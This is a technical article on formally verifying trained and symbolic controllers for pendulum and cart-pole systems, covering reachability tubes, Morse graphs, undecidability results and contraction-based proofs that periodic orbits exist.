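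Measurement noise can also make the torque switch back and forth near a jump. A common remedy is hysteresis, where the controller stores its current direction and changes it only after the state has moved some distance past the boundary. According to the attitude-control survey, a wider hysteresis band makes the controller less sensitive to noise but keeps it in an inefficient direction for longer. The verifier has to track the stored direction as an additional discrete state.

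### From a tube to a certified region

The practical way to prove convergence from a chosen set of distant starts is to compute a tube that encloses all their trajectories for a finite time. If the tube ends inside a certified region of attraction, every start in the set converges to upright, because the region's Lyapunov function guarantees convergence from there.

The worked controller allows a short example. The balancing proof certified the set V ≤ 0.04, which reaches 10.8° from upright. Consider the box

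0.17 ≤ θ ≤ 0.30, −0.3 ≤ ω ≤ 0,

which includes resting leans of up to 17.2°. At its corner θ = 0.30, ω = 0, V is 0.105, about twice the level at which V stops decreasing everywhere. A larger sublevel set of the same V therefore can't prove that this corner converges.

A trajectory can't leave the box through its upper or lower velocity limit, because the acceleration is negative at ω = 0 and at least 0.12 at ω = −0.3. The angle can't exceed 0.30 either, because the velocity is never positive in the box. Whenever ω is above −0.1, the acceleration is below −0.33, so within 0.31 seconds the rod is moving towards upright at 0.1 radians per second or more. It reaches θ = 0.17 in less than 1.7 seconds in total. At that angle, V is at most 0.037 for every velocity between −0.3 and 0, so the state is inside the certified region.

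The function E also gives a proof of convergence from leaning positions at rest in this box, but that proof relies on the special form of the controller. The box proof needs only bounds on the acceleration, which a verifier can also compute for a large network.

Fixed boxes are too crude for a swing-up, so a tube needs boxes that move. *Interval reachability of nonlinear dynamical systems with neural network controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) computes such a tube from a single trajectory of a larger system, the embedding system. For the pendulum, its four variables can be the lower and upper limits of θ and ω. The upper limit of ω, for example, changes at the largest acceleration possible on that side of the box. A pendulum trajectory that starts inside the box therefore cannot cross any of its sides as they move.

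This is fast, but it loses the connection between angle and velocity. For a small box near upright under the worked controller, the widths obey

w_θ' = w_ω, w_ω' = 9w_θ − 6w_ω.

These widths can grow by a factor of 3.5 per second, even though the true trajectories converge. After ten seconds they would be about 250,000 times as large. Jafarpour and colleagues divide the starting set into smaller boxes to improve the enclosure. A certified region also helps, because the calculation can stop as soon as the tube enters it.

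Both proofs must be about the same closed loop. If the proof for the tube assumes that the controller holds its torque for 0.05 seconds, the proof for the region of attraction must assume this too. The region must also include its copies at θ = 2π, −2π and so on, since neighbouring starts may swing up on opposite sides.

### What the verification tools have proved

The best recent comparison of tube calculations comes from the annual ARCH competition, in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on twelve systems with neural controllers.

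CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, sets that can have curved sides. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the error, so it keeps much of the dependence that a box loses. The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes.

With m = 0.5, L = 0.5 and g = 1, the single pendulum obeys θ'' = 2 sin θ + 8T, where T is the torque. The double pendulum has a motor at each joint. The cart-pole controller updates the cart's acceleration every 0.02 seconds. A dash in the table means the tool's results don't include that problem.

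| Problem | Starting set | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | θ in [1, 1.175], ω in [0, 0.2] | θ in [0, 1] from 0.5 to 1 s | verified, 4.1 s | verified, 0.6 s | falsified | verified, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | both angles and velocities in [1, 1.3] | all four in [−1.7, 2] for 1 s | unknown | verified, 67 s | – | verified, 825 s |
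| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | both angles and velocities in [1, 1.3] | all four in [−1.5, 1.5] for 0.4 s | falsified | falsified | – | falsified |
| Cart-pole | x and θ in [−0.1, 0.1], velocities in [−0.05, 0.05] | x, θ and θ' within 0.001 of zero from 8 to 10 s | verified for a smaller set, 227 s | unknown | – | – |

None of these problems is a true swing-up. The single pendulum starts 57° to 67° from upright, far outside the usual range for balancing, but it doesn't need to gain energy over several swings. To meet the requirement from the worst corner, the motor has to exert nearly twice gravity's maximum torque, so it could hold the rod at any angle. The requirement also allows the rod to be 57° from upright after one second, so verification doesn't show that the rod converges to upright.

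The immrax result on the single pendulum differs because Harapanahalli and Coogan let the torque change continuously with the state. In the other tools' analyses, the controller holds its torque constant between updates, as the problem specifies, and the network passes. With continuous feedback, the same network fails because one simulated start does not enter the required range within half a second.

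The cart-pole starts within 5.7° of upright, so this is a balancing problem. CORA verified it only after shrinking each side of the starting set to 40% of its original length, which left 2.6% of the four-dimensional volume. CROWN-Reach's "unknown" result is listed under "Balancing", which is presumably this problem. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control updates make the enclosures looser. The controller updates every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds requires 500 passes through the network.

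With full torque, the Gymnasium pendulum can reach the top in about three seconds, or 60 updates, so the number of steps alone doesn't rule out a swing-up proof. But the enclosures would also have to stay narrow while neighbouring trajectories separate near the top, and the competition doesn't test this.

The competition already includes controllers whose output jumps. In an aircraft problem, a network scores nine climb advisories and the controller picks the one with the highest score. At every step, CROWN-Reach has to check that the bounds leave only one choice for the whole box. A network that chooses between left and right pushes in Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* would need the same check, and the box would have to be split wherever the check failed.

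### Cells and transition graphs

Tubes follow selected starts for a limited time. Cell graphs cover the whole state space and can prove claims about all later times. Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, apply the idea to robot controllers in four steps:

1. Divide the state space into small cells.
2. Draw an arrow from each cell to every cell that its states might reach after a fixed time τ.
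3. Find the recurrent groups. In such a group, the arrows lead from every cell to every other and back. A single cell with an arrow to itself also counts.
4. Record which groups can lead to which others. The result is the Morse graph.

One example has eight cells, numbered 0 to 7. Cells 1 and 2 form one recurrent group, and cells 5 and 6 form another. Every path from cell 0 or 3 leads to the first group, and paths from cell 7 lead to the second. Cell 4 has paths to both, so the graph doesn't determine which group its states end up in.

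The graph may include arrows for transitions that never happen, but it must include one for every transition that can. Then every trajectory that stays in the gridded region follows a path in the graph. There are finitely many cells, so the path must eventually repeat some of them, and repeated cells belong to recurrent groups. If only one recurrent group is reachable from a cell, every such trajectory starting in that cell reaches the group. This alone doesn't prove convergence to upright, but convergence follows if the group lies inside a certified region of attraction.

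All recurrent behaviour in the region, including every rest point and periodic orbit, must lie in one of the graph's groups. A group may contain no true recurrence, however, so proving that a particular orbit exists requires a separate argument. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the joint between the links, Vieira and colleagues attribute one such group to long trajectories that looked recurrent because the cells were coarse.

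The tests used a pendulum starting at any angle, including hanging down, with speeds up to 2π radians per second. One controller was LQR with limited torque. The other was a network trained with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to reach a small neighbourhood of upright. Simulations from a very fine grid of starts provided an estimate of each controller's true region of attraction. The graph identified 97.5% of this region for LQR and 98.5% for the trained network. A competing method that learns a Lyapunov function identified 97.5% for LQR and 30.2% for the network. The graph left 1.25% of the trained controller's state space undecided. For any continuous controller, some cells around the other rest points must stay undecided.

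The LQR graph had three groups with no exit, each a candidate attractor. The worked controller also has three: upright and the two rest points near hanging. When Vieira and colleagues raised the torque limit in a further test, an attractor and a saddle merged and disappeared. This is expected from the balance of forces. With full torque against gravity, the rod can rest at one angle above the horizontal and one below it, and the two meet at the horizontal when the torque limit reaches mgl.

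These pendulum results are not yet theorems. To draw the arrows, the program simulates the motion from the corners of each cell for time τ and surrounds each endpoint with a ball of radius Ld/2, where d is the cell's diameter. L must be an upper bound on how much the motion can stretch distances over that time, but Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that they have only an estimate of it. If the estimate is too small, the program may omit an arrow, and the conclusion may then be false.

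For the worked controller, we can easily find a true bound on L. If we measure speed in units of √15 radians per second, L is at most e^(√15 τ), or about 48 for τ = 1 second. Each ball then has a radius of 24 cell diameters, so each cell has arrows to thousands of cells. A shorter τ gives smaller balls, but slow states then stay in their cells, and those cells count as recurrent even if every trajectory eventually leaves. A validated integrator could instead enclose the image of each cell directly, which would make the arrows rigorous and probably much fewer.

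The pendulum took 6.6 million simulation steps per controller. Vieira and colleagues didn't test a cart-pole, but they did test the acrobot, which also has four state variables. It took 1.1 billion steps with LQR and 2.1 billion with a controller that combined LQR and a trained network. *MORALS* (2023) extends the method to systems with many variables by building the graph in a learned space with fewer dimensions. A proof about the original system would then also need a bound on what the compression loses.

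*Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions* (ten Voorde, 2024) applies a related method to the cart-pole. The thesis replaces the arrows with lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving from one cell to another. Its neural networks model the cart-pole under three existing controllers, which balance the pole while the cart moves left, moves right or stays in place. The method determines when to switch between these controllers. The guarantees apply to the network models, and experiments test how well they carry over to the actual system. The task is again balancing, so the thesis doesn't provide a cart-pole counterpart to the pendulum's global graphs.

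### No algorithm for every network

Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can take any ReLU network, plant, set of starts and set of targets and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether any start ever reaches a target. The problem is therefore called undecidable, and it remains so even if there is only one start and the plant simply copies the network's output into the next state.

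The proof turns a computer program into a control loop. A two-counter machine is a simple computer that stores two whole numbers, the counters, and the current line number p. Its instructions add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 unless the counter is zero, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it eventually stops.

A ReLU network can carry out one instruction. For example, the subtraction is ReLU(c − 1). A network can also test whether the program is at line k, because for whole numbers

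ReLU(ReLU(p − k + 1) − 2 ReLU(p − k))

equals 1 if p = k and 0 otherwise. Schilling and Zimmermann combine such parts into a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Each pass through the loop executes one instruction, so the loop reaches the target "stop line" exactly when the program stops. An algorithm for the control problem would therefore also decide which programs stop, which is impossible.

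The theorem rules out a single method that works for every network, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular network. Such proofs exist for the worked controller and the verified competition problems. A fixed time limit can also make the problem solvable. One pass through a ReLU network turns a polyhedron into finitely many polyhedra. If each step of the plant does the same, a program can compute every state reachable in, say, 60 steps, because the number of polyhedra stays finite, though it may be enormous.

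The unlimited-time problem remains undecidable even when the angles and speeds are limited. Schilling and Zimmermann cite an earlier undecidability result by Siegelmann and Sontag for networks whose neurons output only values between 0 and 1. The difficulty comes from allowing arbitrary networks and arbitrarily many steps.

A program that checks one step, then two, then three will eventually find any reachable target under the same conditions on the plant, but it will run forever if the target is unreachable. Proving that no trajectory ever reaches a bad state therefore requires something that covers all later times at once, such as an invariant set. The ellipse V ≤ 0.04 is such a set for the worked controller, but no algorithm can find a suitable set for every network that has one and also recognise every network that doesn't.

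## How the existence of a periodic orbit is proved

Invariant sets can also prove that a controller fails. A periodic orbit returns exactly to its starting state, so its states form an invariant set. If none of them is upright, a trajectory that starts on the orbit never converges to upright.

A simulated trajectory that seems to repeat doesn't prove that a periodic orbit exists, because two states that agree to ten digits may differ in the eleventh. An exact match between stored states isn't proof either, because a computer can store only finitely many numbers. If the speed stays bounded and the program reduces the angle to a single turn, a long enough simulation always repeats a stored state, whether or not the true closed loop has a periodic orbit.

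Cyranka and colleagues write the whole orbit as the solution of a system of equations. They then prove that an exact solution exists close to an approximate one.

### One equation for the whole orbit

Let g be the closed-loop map for one simulated step, and suppose the orbit has m steps. The unknown X contains all m states x₀, x₁, …, xₘ₋₁. Each state has to follow from the one before it, and the first has to follow from the last. The map G collects the errors in these conditions:

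G(X) = (x₀ + (2πj, 0) − g(xₘ₋₁), x₁ − g(x₀), x₂ − g(x₁), …, xₘ₋₁ − g(xₘ₋₂)).

The errors are all zero exactly when the states repeat up to j whole turns. A pendulum that wobbles without going over the top has j = 0, and one that makes one full turn before repeating has j = 1 or j = −1, depending on its direction. The shift is valid because a whole turn changes neither the pendulum's acceleration nor the controller's inputs. The program represents 2π by an interval that contains it.

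Each state has two unknowns for the pendulum and four for the cart-pole. One pendulum orbit whose existence Cyranka and colleagues proved has 1,870 steps, and therefore about 3,740 unknowns.

Some zeros of G are not new orbits. With j = 0, the upright equilibrium repeated m times is a zero, and so is a shorter orbit repeated several times. The proof therefore has to locate the zero accurately enough to exclude these cases. The same enclosure of the states also gives a lower bound on their distance from upright.

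To find a candidate orbit, Cyranka and colleagues run an evolutionary search for starting states with very poor returns. They then take a part of the trajectory that nearly closes and improve it with Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces X by X − DG(X)⁻¹G(X), where DG is the Jacobian of G. This gives an approximate zero X̄ of G. These steps don't have to be rigorous, because the proof checks X̄ afterwards.

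### Why the proof treats all the states as unknowns

Solving gᵐ(x₀) = x₀ + (2πj, 0) for x₀ alone, where gᵐ means m applications of g, would involve far fewer unknowns. However, the program would then have to enclose the result of all m steps, and the wrapping effect would widen the enclosure at each step.

In G, each row applies g only once, to a small box around a stored state. The program never uses the output box of one row as the input to the next, so the widths don't multiply. A matrix of ordinary numbers accounts for how an error in one state affects all the others. If the orbit is very sensitive, this matrix has large entries and the proof may still fail.

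Cyranka and colleagues needed numbers with 163 binary digits, about three times as many as in double precision, to follow one pendulum solution for 1,000 steps with intervals. For their large cart-pole network, with hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons, wrapping prevented them from computing rigorous penalties along long solutions. They could still enclose periodic orbits for the same network by solving for all the states together.

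### The contraction argument

The proof uses a simplified Newton step,

T(X) = X − A G(X),

where A is a fixed matrix close to the inverse of DG(X̄). If A is invertible, T leaves a point unchanged exactly when G is zero there. So it is enough to prove that T has a fixed point near X̄.

Let ‖X‖ be the largest absolute value of any entry of X. The matching norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. Choose a radius r* and find numbers Y, Z₀ and Z₂ such that

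- ‖A G(X̄)‖ ≤ Y
- ‖I − A DG(X̄)‖ ≤ Z₀
- ‖A (DG(X̄ + δ) − DG(X̄))‖ ≤ Z₂ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r*

By the theorem, if Z₀ + Z₂ < 1 and Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) ≤ r*, then G has exactly one zero within r* of X̄. This zero is at most Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) from X̄.

To see why, differentiate T. At a point X̄ + δ its derivative is

I − A DG(X̄ + δ) = [I − A DG(X̄)] − A [DG(X̄ + δ) − DG(X̄)],

which has norm at most Z₀ + Z₂. By the mean value inequality, T therefore reduces the distance between any two points within r* of X̄ to at most Z₀ + Z₂ times what it was. Because this factor is below 1, T is a contraction there.

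T must also map some ball around X̄ into itself. Since T(X̄) − X̄ = −A G(X̄), T moves the centre by at most Y. It therefore sends any point within r of X̄ to a point within (Z₀ + Z₂)r + Y of X̄, and this distance is at most r if r ≥ Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂). For any such r up to r*, Banach's fixed-point theorem gives exactly one fixed point in the ball of radius r. The smallest such r bounds the distance from X̄ to the fixed point, and taking r = r* shows that there is no other fixed point within r* of X̄. We don't have to check separately that A is invertible, because if Z₀ is below 1, the product A DG(X̄) is invertible, and so is A.

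Kuehn and Queirolo (2022), in *Computer Validation of Neural Network Dynamics*, use the same operator but look for a suitable radius by solving an inequality. They bound second derivatives, so the variation in the derivative grows in proportion to r, and the condition for success becomes

Y + Z₁r + Z₂r² − r < 0.

Their Z₁ corresponds to Z₀ above, but their Z₂ is a bound per unit of radius. The left-hand side is called the radii polynomial, and its two roots give the smallest and largest radii that work, as long as the second-derivative bound holds up to the larger root.

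### Computing the three bounds

Cyranka and colleagues' program, written in Julia, computes the derivatives by automatic differentiation. It stores a derivative with each value and applies the chain rule at every operation. For −2 tanh x, it starts with the pair (x, 1), moves to (tanh x, 1 − tanh² x), and ends with (−2 tanh x, −2(1 − tanh² x)). If x is an interval, the program returns two intervals, one containing every value of the function on x and the other every slope.

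For Y, the program evaluates G at X̄ in interval arithmetic, multiplies by A, and takes the upper end of the interval computed for the norm. It finds Z₀ in the same way from the derivative at X̄. For Z₂, it evaluates the derivative over the box of radius r* around X̄, subtracts the derivative at the centre, and again multiplies by A. The entries of A are ordinary rounded numbers, because the theorem applies to any A for which the bounds hold.

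The program usually starts with r* = 10⁻⁴ and reduces it if Z₂ is too large. If r* falls below Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂), the proof also fails, and a more accurate X̄ is needed.

### A two-step orbit by hand

Consider a system whose next state is simply the output of a one-neuron controller, so that

g(x) = −2 tanh x.

The origin is a fixed point. A simulation started elsewhere soon seems to alternate between about 1.915 and −1.915. To prove that a true two-step orbit exists there, take m = 2. The state is not an angle, so there is no shift, and

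G(x₀, x₁) = (x₀ + 2 tanh x₁, x₁ + 2 tanh x₀).

At X̄ = (1.915, −1.915), we have 2 tanh 1.915 ≈ 1.91500671, so G(X̄) ≈ (−6.71 × 10⁻⁶, 6.71 × 10⁻⁶). The derivative of G at X̄ has ones on the diagonal and 2(1 − tanh² 1.915) ≈ 0.16637 in both other entries. For A we can round the inverse of this matrix to two decimals, which gives 1.03 on the diagonal and −0.17 elsewhere. Let r* = 0.01.

Both entries of A G(X̄) have absolute value (1.03 + 0.17) × 6.71 × 10⁻⁶, or about 8.05 × 10⁻⁶, so we can take Y = 8.1 × 10⁻⁶.

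The diagonal entries of I − A DG(X̄) are about −0.00172, and the off-diagonal entries are about −0.00137. The absolute values in each row sum to about 0.00308, so Z₀ = 0.0031 is enough. If A were the exact inverse of DG(X̄), this bound would be zero.

**Z₂.** When x₀ and x₁ each move by up to 0.01, the off-diagonal entries of DG stay between 0.1632 and 0.1696, so they change by at most 0.0033. Multiplying this by the row sum of A, 1.2, gives 0.00396, so we can take Z₂ = 0.004.

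The sum Z₀ + Z₂ is 0.0071, and

Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) = 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ / 0.9929 < 8.2 × 10⁻⁶,

which is far below r* = 0.01. The theorem therefore proves that G has a zero within 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ of (1.915, −1.915) in each coordinate. Its two states have opposite signs, so this is a true two-step orbit and not a fixed point repeated twice. More accurate arithmetic puts the states at about ±1.915008, so the bound on the distance is only about 2% larger than the actual distance.

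A different r* changes the result. With r* = 1, Z₂ rises to about 0.944 and the proof still works. It locates the orbit only to within 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, but it excludes any other zero with x₀ between 0.915 and 2.915 and x₁ between −2.915 and −0.915. With r* = 1.1, the proof fails because Z₂ exceeds 1. It also fails with r* = 5 × 10⁻⁶, because this is smaller than Y.

### Clipping, ReLU and division by zero

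The theorem assumes that G is continuously differentiable near X̄, but this fails at some points for these closed loops. Clipping makes the slope change abruptly at the Gymnasium pendulum's torque and speed limits, and a ReLU neuron's slope changes abruptly where its input is zero. Some symbolic controllers, which are short formulas that stand in for a trained network, also divide by quantities that can be zero.

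Cyranka and colleagues wrote the map g so that Julia stops with an error whenever an input interval contains a point where g is undefined or not smooth. An evaluation that finishes without an error therefore also proves that the map is smooth on the box. For example, if the controller requests a torque somewhere in [2.3, 2.4], clipping turns every value in this interval into 2, so the slope is zero and the calculation continues. If the interval is [1.9, 2.1], the program reports an error because clipping has a corner at 2.

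Orbits can therefore include states at a limit, as long as the value before clipping is clearly beyond it. At least two of the pendulum orbits that Cyranka and colleagues list start at the speed limit of 8 radians per second. Clipping makes the proof slightly easier there, because small errors in the velocity before clipping don't change the velocity after it.

When the program reports an error, a smaller r* often helps, because a smaller box may lie entirely on one side of the corner. It can't help if the orbit itself passes through a corner. Large networks have many more corners to avoid. In a ReLU network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons, an orbit of 100 states has 70,000 neuron inputs, and none of them can be zero anywhere in its box.

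The smoothness requirement is stricter than necessary. At a ReLU corner, one could use the whole interval of slopes from 0 to 1, and T would still be a contraction if the resulting bound stayed below 1. This doesn't work at a jump, where the slope has no finite bound.

The proof depends only on the m states and small boxes around them, not on the motion between them. One formula for the pendulum divides by cos θ, which is zero when the rod is horizontal. A spinning rod has to pass through the horizontal, but the simulated rod moves in steps and can skip over it. The proof therefore works for the simulator, but a proof in continuous time would have to follow the solution across the jump in the torque.

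### When the step size does not fit

The period P of a periodic motion of the differential equation is usually not a whole multiple of h. The simulated states may then stay close to the motion's closed path but land in slightly different places on every round. In that case G has no zero for the chosen m, even though the plot looks periodic.

Cyranka and colleagues illustrate this with the oscillator x'' = −x. In polar coordinates it becomes r' = 0 and φ' = 1, where φ is the angle in the plane of position and velocity. Euler's rule moves the angle by exactly h per step and keeps the radius constant. With h = 0.05, a full circle takes 2π/0.05 ≈ 125.66 steps. Since π is irrational, no number of these steps adds up to a whole number of circles, and the states eventually fill the circle densely. Reducing h by 0.27% to 2π/126 makes the states repeat after 126 steps.

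In these coordinates Euler's rule solves the equations exactly, so the step size is the only obstacle. But the simulators for the pendulum and the cart-pole don't use polar coordinates. If we apply explicit Euler to position x and velocity y, one step gives (x + hy, y − hx). The squared distance from the origin becomes

(x + hy)² + (y − hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²).

The radius grows at every step, by about 17% over 126 steps with h = 0.05. The simulation therefore has no periodic orbit except at the origin, for any positive step size. With semi-implicit Euler, the states stay on an ellipse, and they repeat after 126 steps if h = 2 sin(π/126) ≈ 0.04986.

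The oscillator is a special case because its orbits form a continuous family, one for each radius. The theorem cannot prove that any particular one exists, because it only establishes zeros that have no others nearby. A controlled pendulum can have an isolated orbit that attracts nearby trajectories, and this attraction can offset the outward drift of explicit Euler. When the step size h is small, the simulated system then typically has a closed curve near the original orbit. Whether the states on this curve repeat after m steps still depends on h.

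Even if they do repeat, the proof can fail because DG is nearly singular. The multipliers of an orbit are the eigenvalues of the derivative of the closed-loop map over one full period, and DG is singular exactly when one of them is 1. In continuous time, every periodic orbit of these systems has a multiplier of 1, because moving the starting point slightly along the orbit gives the same orbit. A simulator with a small step therefore has a multiplier close to 1. The entries of A can then become very large, so Y can be large even when the residual is small.

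When the proof fails at a fixed step size, Cyranka and colleagues treat h as another unknown. The new map has one more equation to match:

G₂(h, X) = (η(x₀), x₀ + (2πj, 0) − g(h, xₘ₋₁), x₁ − g(h, x₀), …, xₘ₋₁ − g(h, xₘ₋₂)).

In practice η is linear. For example, η(x₀) = θ₀ − c fixes the starting angle at c. The starting point can then no longer slide along the orbit, and h can be adjusted so that the last step closes the orbit. The bounds Y, Z₀ and Z₂ work as before, with h as one more coordinate of the box.

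The adjustment is usually small. Rounding P/h to the nearest whole number m changes h by at most about 1/(2m) of its value, which is 2% for an orbit of 25 steps and 0.4% for one of 126.

But the theorem now proves only that the simulator has a periodic orbit at some step size h* close to the original h = 0.05, not at h itself. The computer usually can't store h* exactly, so no actual simulation uses it. If no multiplier at h* equals 1, periodic orbits also exist for all step sizes sufficiently close to h*, but the proof doesn't determine whether h is close enough.

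This limitation affects many of the published orbits. Cyranka and colleagues' tables contain 109 entries for their symbolic pendulum controllers, some of which may describe the same orbit from different starting states. The proof holds at exactly the stated step size for 52 entries, and the other 57 have a free step size. For one controller under explicit Euler with h = 0.05, they proved a 26-step orbit at exactly that step size, but 27-step orbits only at slightly different ones. Every cart-pole orbit in their tables has a free step size. For the large network, the actual step size is up to 2% smaller than the nominal 0.005 or 0.01.

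### Earlier proofs about pendulums and networks

Rychlik traces contraction proofs with computed bounds to Oscar Lanford, who in 1982 used interval bounds to prove the existence of a fixed point that describes how chaos arises in many systems. Lanford was solving for a function instead of a list of states, but his proof also started from an approximate solution and a contraction.

A different approach uses only the positions of sets. In the two-step example, two applications of g map the interval [1.9, 1.93] into about [1.9146, 1.9154]. This image lies inside the original interval, so by the intermediate value theorem some point returns exactly to where it started. This proof is shorter than the one with Y, Z₀ and Z₂ and doesn't use derivatives, but it doesn't show that there is only one such point. For a long orbit, one would have to either enclose the image of a set after all m steps or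 build a chain of suitable sets along the orbit.

Bánhelyi, Csendes and colleagues, in *A Computer–Assisted Proof of Σ3-Chaos in the Forced Damped Pendulum Equation*, use this idea for a pendulum with friction and a periodic external force,

x'' + 0.1x' + sin x = cos t,

where x is the angle from the hanging position. They choose three small quadrilaterals in the plane of angle and velocity and copy them at every shift of 2π. A validated integrator then follows each quadrilateral for one period of the force. It shows that the image stretches across three quadrilaterals in one of these groups, with two opposite edges landing on either side of each. An arrow from one quadrilateral to another records such a crossing, and the shift between the copies records how many turns the pendulum has made.

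Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which generalises the intermediate value argument to more dimensions, implies that every closed loop of arrows contains a periodic orbit, and there are infinitely many such loops. Bánhelyi and colleagues also prove that in each period of the force, the pendulum can pass the bottom once clockwise, once counterclockwise or not at all, in any order. Capiński and colleagues later obtained similar results for a driven pendulum without friction. For one choice of parameters, they prove that for every fraction p/q between 0 and 2, there is an orbit that makes p turns in q periods of the force, relative to a suitable reference count.

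Both proofs establish infinitely many orbits at once, whereas the contraction theorem establishes one at a time. But they need the motion to stretch sets across one another, which need not happen around an orbit that attracts nearby trajectories. For such an orbit, one could instead look for a box of states that the motion carries back inside itself. Neither pendulum has a controller, and the force depends only on time.

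Kuehn and Queirolo brought the contraction method to neural networks, but without a plant. They treat a recurrent network, whose neurons feed back into one another, as the differential equation

x' = tanh(Ŵx), with Ŵ = W − Wᵀ + γI + P.

W and P are random matrices, P is small, and γ is an adjustable number. The network has a rest point at x = 0. Since the eigenvalues of W − Wᵀ are purely imaginary, the eigenvalues of Ŵ lie close to the imaginary axis when γ is near zero, and increasing γ moves them all to the right by the same amount. When a single pair crosses the axis, a Hopf bifurcation normally occurs, in which a family of small periodic orbits branches off from the rest point.

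Kuehn and Queirolo solve for bifurcation points rather than for the orbits. The unknowns in their equations are the rest point, γ, the imaginary eigenvalue, and the real and imaginary parts of its eigenvector. With n neurons this makes 3n + 2 unknowns, or 1,202 for their largest network of 400 neurons. For that network they found 200 bifurcation points numerically and proved that 198 of them exist. They also use interval arithmetic to check that no other eigenvalue lies on the imaginary axis and that a further coefficient, which determines the type of bifurcation, is not zero.

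A standard theorem then gives periodic orbits near each confirmed bifurcation. In their main example, all of these orbits are unstable. They followed the orbits to larger amplitudes with ordinary numerical software, so their proofs don't cover the larger orbits. The method also requires a lot of computation. According to Queirolo's *Walter Benjamin Fellowship Final Report*, validation usually multiplies the computing resources a calculation needs by at least four.

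Cyranka and colleagues applied the contraction method to a different kind of system, a closed loop of a trained controller and a plant. They solved for the orbit itself, so it can be large and far from any rest point. To their knowledge, this is the first proof of a periodic orbit for a deep neural controller.

All of their orbits belong to the discrete simulator and may have no counterpart in continuous time. In Rychlik's example with Heun's method, when the first variable is zero, every positive solution of the differential equation decays to zero, but the simulator's second variable cycles through values near 4.61, 7.21, 3.97 and 6.97. The theorem with Y, Z₀ and Z₂ could prove that this cycle exists in the simulator, using only four unknowns.

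## Periodic orbits and persistent solutions proved in trained controllers

Cyranka and colleagues published their orbit proofs at the ECAI conference in 2023, as part of a comparison between large networks and simpler controllers that imitate them. Engineers may prefer a one-line formula to a network with over a hundred thousand weights because a person can read the formula. The study found that the formulas perform much worse than the large networks when the simulator changes, and that some fail even in the original simulator.

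### From a large network to a short formula

For each task, TD3 first trains a large network. A program then draws a random sample from the replay buffer, the record of states visited during training, and fits two kinds of simpler controller to the network's outputs. One is a small network with 10 neurons for the pendulum and 25 for the cart-pole. The other is a symbolic controller, which an evolutionary search assembles from additions, multiplications, divisions and constants. A complexity limit k caps the number of operations.

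Imitation alone works badly. At this stage a pendulum formula had a mean return of −1,061, against −149 for the network. The last step therefore adjusts the constants to raise the return directly. It uses either gradients computed through the simulated episodes or CMA-ES, an algorithm that draws a batch of random candidates, keeps the best and shifts its sampling towards them. The study lists ten pendulum formulas, five for each way of tuning, with k from 7 to 19. The gradient-tuned formula with k = 9 is

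u = −[(1.30ω + 4.18 sin θ) cos θ + 0.36 sin θ] / 0.52,

before the simulator clips it to the torque limit.

Cyranka and colleagues also tested a formula that Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues had published in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021):

u = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27.

### Returns under a different simulator

In the study, a controller counts as robust if its returns stay good when the integration rule changes or the step size shrinks. The table gives mean returns over 100 pendulum episodes. Episodes with h = 0.025 have about twice as many steps, so the last two columns show half the original figures.

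| Controller | Semi-implicit, h = 0.05 (native) | Explicit, h = 0.05 | Semi-implicit, h = 0.025, halved | Explicit, h = 0.025, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | −149 | −138 | −149 | −139 |
| Small network | −157 | −304 | −156 | −145 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −159 | −497 |
| k = 9, tuned by CMA-ES | −165 | −659 | −166 | −510 |
| k = 9, tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 | −216 | −455 |

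In the native simulator, the published formula scores almost the same as the large network. Under explicit Euler with the same step size, the formula's mean return falls to −703, while the network's improves slightly. Nearly all the loss in the table comes from explicit Euler. Once we correct for the number of steps, halving the step under the semi-implicit rule moves the formula's mean return only from −150 to −159, although Cyranka and colleagues write that halving the step also changes its performance dramatically.

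The fall to −703 probably means that more than half of the starts never settle. The worst start the search found for this formula under explicit Euler has a return of −5,391 over 1,000 steps, or about −1,078 per 200-step episode. If every episode either goes normally, with a return of about −150, or fails throughout, with a return of −1,078, then about 60% of episodes must fail to produce a mean of −703. The standard deviation would then be about 455, close to the study's 445.

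### Searching for bad starts

To find the trajectories behind these losses, the program uses CMA-ES again, this time to look for starting states that maximise a penalty over a long episode. For the pendulum the penalty is the negative of the reward. For the cart-pole it is

−cos θ + ½θ'² + ½x'²,

where −cos θ is the negative of the ordinary reward. The velocity terms make the search sensitive to a cart that keeps moving while the pole stands upright. The search also lets the simulation continue after the cart has left its track.

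After several searches, the program ranks the candidates by penalty. For each one, it tries to use the contraction theorem to prove that a periodic orbit exists nearby. It also tries to certify the candidate as a persistent solution, with interval bounds on the state and the return.

### Pendulums that spin forever

Theorem 2 of the study concerns the published formula. It states that the closed loop has a periodic orbit in each of these simulators:

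- semi-implicit Euler with h = 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.001
- explicit Euler with h = 0.05, 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.001

On each orbit the rod makes one full turn and returns to its starting state. The theorem doesn't cover the native simulator, where the rod went upright from all 100 starting states tested.

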